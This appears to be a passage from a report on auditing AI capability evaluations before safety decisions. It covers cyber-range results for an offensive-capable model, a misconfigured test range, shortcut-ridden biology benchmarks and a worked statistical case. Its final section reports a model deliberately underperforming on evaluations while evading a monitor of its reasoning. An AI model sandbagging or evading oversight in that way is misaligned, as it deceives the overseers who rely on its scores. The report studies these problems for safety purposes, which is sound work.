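The new vulnerabilities are the best evidence of a real gain. Astra can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported, and a grader is unlikely to misjudge a working attack. The software's maintainers can also check the attack themselves. In Irregular's tests, Astra found and exploited flaws in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile phone. The Critical threshold concerns what a model can do, so these successes count even though they don't show how often Astra fails.

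OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system to attack. They supervised for safety but gave no ideas or directions. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that their test version lacked some of the official release's defences, so they had Astra adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

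Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its browser result came from a setup with one of the browser's main defences switched off. Effort may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's experts used the highest reasoning setting, allowed web access and let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once, while Irregular tested without internet access. But the difference in results means that the claim about hardened targets rested mainly on OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI is withholding the names of the products to protect their users.

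The evidence for a large gain is very strong. The evidence that Astra fits the exact wording of the threshold is weaker, because two targets are not "many". This made little difference to the decision, since a q of 50% would have justified the same safeguards as a q of 95%.

### A setup error in Britain's hardest cyber range

Three months after the rating, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the same kind of ability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's most difficult cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into, and this one imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. Both Astra models took over the research part of the network in every completed run, while Sol never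 did.

The models were supposed to start outside the protected network, with no passwords, but a mistake in the router's settings gave them more access. According to the technical report quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), a model could make its connections look as if they came from inside the network. It could then reach protected services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. AISI says the models effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold.

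An attack on a company's network has two stages, getting in and then reaching the goal. If a is the chance of getting in and b is the chance of reaching the goal from there, the chance of the whole attack succeeding is a × b. The test measured only b. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only 5% of the time, so b is probably at least 78%. The test provides almost no information about a, so it can't show that Astra could have taken over this network from outside.

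The error does not undermine the result for the second stage. The models still had no passwords and no planted route, and AISI reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The error also probably doesn't explain the difference between models, because Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed every time. AISI notes, however, that Sol might have succeeded with more time or a different prompt.

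Other features of the range also limit what the result means. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no security team watching it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. That setup is right for measuring capability, but the result doesn't predict what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

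AISI considers the result support for OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly for the condition about new attacks carried out from start to finish. The result only partly supports that condition because the entry stage was largely missing. The proper remedy is to rerun the test on a repaired range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI's next version will test the two starting points separately, which would measure a and b. OpenAI has no reason to relax its safeguards in the meantime, since its rating came before this test and rests on other evidence. Attackers also often get their foothold by other means, such as a stolen password, and b is the relevant number for them.

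### An apparent loss: has the model forgotten hazardous biology?

A safety decision can also depend on a fall in a score. A developer may try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, then point to a low test score as evidence that the attempt worked. If the score is misleadingly low, someone may drop a safeguard that is still needed.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents about hazardous biology filtered out. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

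Guessing can score much higher than that on this test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so a model could get that score on the full test without knowing any biology. They also showed three other language models the options without the questions, and each got at least half right. All three were right on 405 questions, or 32% of the test. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20.

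The researchers scored these 405 questions separately from the other 868:

| Training data | All questions | Answerable without the question | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

With the weaker filter, the overall score fell by 11.6 points. The 405 shortcut questions make up less than a third of the test but account for 5.3 of those points (0.318 × 16.5), nearly half of the fall. On the other 868 questions, the score fell by 9.3 points, far more than chance would plausibly explain, but the filtered models still scored nine or ten points above random guessing.

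Those remaining points could come from knowledge or from leftover shortcuts. The researchers removed a question only if all three models had guessed it, so questions that two of the three could guess are still there. They therefore ran a second test, which shows the model each possible answer separately and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. The model can't compare the answers or pick the longest. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test, which is better evidence that they lack the knowledge.

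Removing the shortcut questions may also remove some that test knowledge. If three of the options are false statements about biology and one is true, a model that knows the subject can choose the true one without seeing the question. The two sets of questions don't cleanly separate guesswork from knowledge, so it makes sense to report the scores on both.

A low score can also exaggerate a loss of capability. Filtering might have removed many multiple-choice exercises from the training data, leaving a model that had learned the biology but handled the format badly. The researchers checked this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same extra practice with general multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points and the gap remained, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause it. Someone evaluating a finished chatbot should also count refusals, because a refusal gets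 the same mark as a wrong answer.

Even a sound WMDP-Bio result shows only which facts the model has stored, not whether it could carry out a project or what it could do with a search engine. In a decision about whether to drop a safeguard, q is the probability that the dangerous ability remains, and C is the loss from keeping an unnecessary safeguard. With a cut-off of 5%, the developer would need to be more than 95% sure that the ability is gone before dropping the safeguard.

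### The checks in order

Before a safety decision, it makes sense to do the quickest checks first. Calculating chance variation comes near the start because it takes minutes. The times below are rough estimates for a suite of a few hundred tasks.

| | Check | Cost | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the eight settings, and look at the logs of failed runs | A few hours | A setting differs or nobody recorded it, or many runs ended in a timeout or crash |
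| 2 | Calculate the paired margin of error | Minutes | The margin includes zero |
| 3 | Count the right answers of each kind, and score a constant answer and an agent that does nothing | Up to a day | Either gets a substantial score |
| 4 | Compare parse rates and refusals, and read some unparsed outputs | A few hours | The rates differ between the runs, or readable answers got no credit |
| 5 | Read random samples of passes and failures from both runs | Several days of expert time | The grader made more mistakes on one model than on the other |
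| 6 | Rerun both models under both setups, with several prompts | Days, plus computing | The change shrinks or disappears |
| 7 | Test both models on new, private items | Weeks | The change is much smaller on the new items |

A fault in the evaluation may explain only part of a change in the score, so the evaluator should correct the score and keep investigating whatever change remains. People tend to stop at the first explanation they like, which has the same effect as auditing only the failures.

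Checking should stop when no remaining check could move q across the cut-off. If q is 80% and the cut-off is 5%, a check that could only lower q to 30% is useful for the public record but can't change the decision. The precaution should start before the first check and end only when q falls below the cut-off.

The same list applies to a worrying drop in score, but some rows matter more. Timeouts, refusals, unparsed answers and a poor prompt can all hide an ability the model has, while leaked answers and lax graders mostly make it appear to have one it lacks.

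### A worked case: from 20% to 55%

Suppose a developer's new model scores 55% on a suite of 200 hacking tasks, up from 20% for the old model, and its policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%. On the first day, the developer limits the model's cyber features to vetted users, which is the measure with a 5% cut-off in the earlier table, and then starts on the list.

The old model had one hour per task and the new one had four. Thirty of the old model's 160 failures ended at the time limit, and it solves 14 of those when it gets four hours. That raises its score from 40 tasks (20%) to 54 (27%) and shrinks the new model's gain from 35 percentage points to 28.

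Chance doesn't explain the rest. Of the 200 tasks, both models solved 50, only the new model solved 60, and only the old one solved 4, so the new model scores 28 points higher. The paired standard error is √64 / 200, or 4 points, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and the parser found an answer in every output that contained one.

Next, experts read 50 of the new model's 110 passes. In ten of them, the model used a password left in the test environment by mistake, which suggests about 22 undeserved passes in total. The experts also read 45 of its 90 failures and find two complete attacks that the grader missed, which suggests four in total. The corrected score is (110 − 22 + 4) / 200, or 46%, give or take about five points. The experts find neither error in samples from the old model's run.

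A score of 46% is below the policy's line of 50%, but it may be too low, because the new model might have solved some of those tasks without the password. The developer removes the password, repairs the grader and reruns both models. The old model again solves 54 tasks, and the new one solves 98, or 49%. The standard error of that score is 3.5 points, so the probability that the new model's true success rate on such tasks exceeds 50% is about 39%.

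The developer then writes 100 new tasks, and the model solves 46. Combined with the earlier result, the model has solved 144 of 300 tasks, or 48%, and q falls to about 24%. Getting q below 5% would take around 1,700 tasks in total, with the score still at 48%, so the developer stops measuring. It also skips the search for better prompts, because the precaution is already in place and a higher score would not change that.

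About 13 of the 35 points were an artifact, and the remaining 22 were a real gain. With q at 24%, the developer should keep the limit on cyber features, since the cut-off for extending it is still 5% if the cost and the prevented harm both grow in proportion to time. The cut-off for holding the model back for six months was 25%, so under the rule the developer should not hold it back. Because q is so close to that cut-off, the developer should recheck its estimates of C and L before relying on the rule.

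### What official and reporting standards ask for

Three recent documents cover many of the same topics as this report. The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark, running and debugging the test, analyzing the results statistically, and wording claims carefully. It overlaps most with this report's checks on settings, marking and chance. The guidance is voluntary and applies to benchmarks in general, so it doesn't specify when a doubtful score should trigger a safeguard.

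Companies that sign the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to run rigorous, reproducible evaluations of their most capable models, and to put enough effort into elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could achieve. They also agree to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, partly because a test may not bring out everything the model can do. The margin serves a similar purpose to the cut-off for q. In the worked case, a developer with a 50% line and a five-point margin would have added safeguards at 46%, without calculating a probability. A fixed margin is easier to audit, but it doesn't adjust to how serious a mistake would be.

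STREAM, a reporting standard from August 2025, covers chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports. Among other things, it asks for the model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the quality of the answer key and the uncertainty of the score. It also asks developers to state which results would have overturned their conclusion. This is worth adding to the list above because a developer who has written down the cut-off in advance can't easily move it after seeing the score.

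None of the three sets an order for the checks or a rule for when to stop. They also focus on evaluating one model properly, but judging a reported change requires two comparable runs. A developer could report a new model's test in full without telling readers whether the old model had the same time limit.

### When a low score can't be cleared

These checks detect faults in the test, so they can't reveal a model that underperforms on purpose. OpenAI reports in the system card that when it pushed Astra to evade monitors that read its written reasoning, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. This shows that monitoring a model's reasoning may not reveal deliberate underperformance. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it underperforms unprompted, and OpenAI found that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

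A model that has the dangerous ability and is hiding it would also score low on clean tests. More low scores therefore can't bring the probability that the model has the ability below the probability that it has the ability and is hiding it. Suppose the probability of hiding is 2%. If the precaution can be lifted when the probability that the model has the ability is below 5%, a careful low score can still justify lifting it. If the cut-off is 1%, a low score can't justify that, and more tests of the same kind won't help. The developer would need separate evidence that the model was trying.
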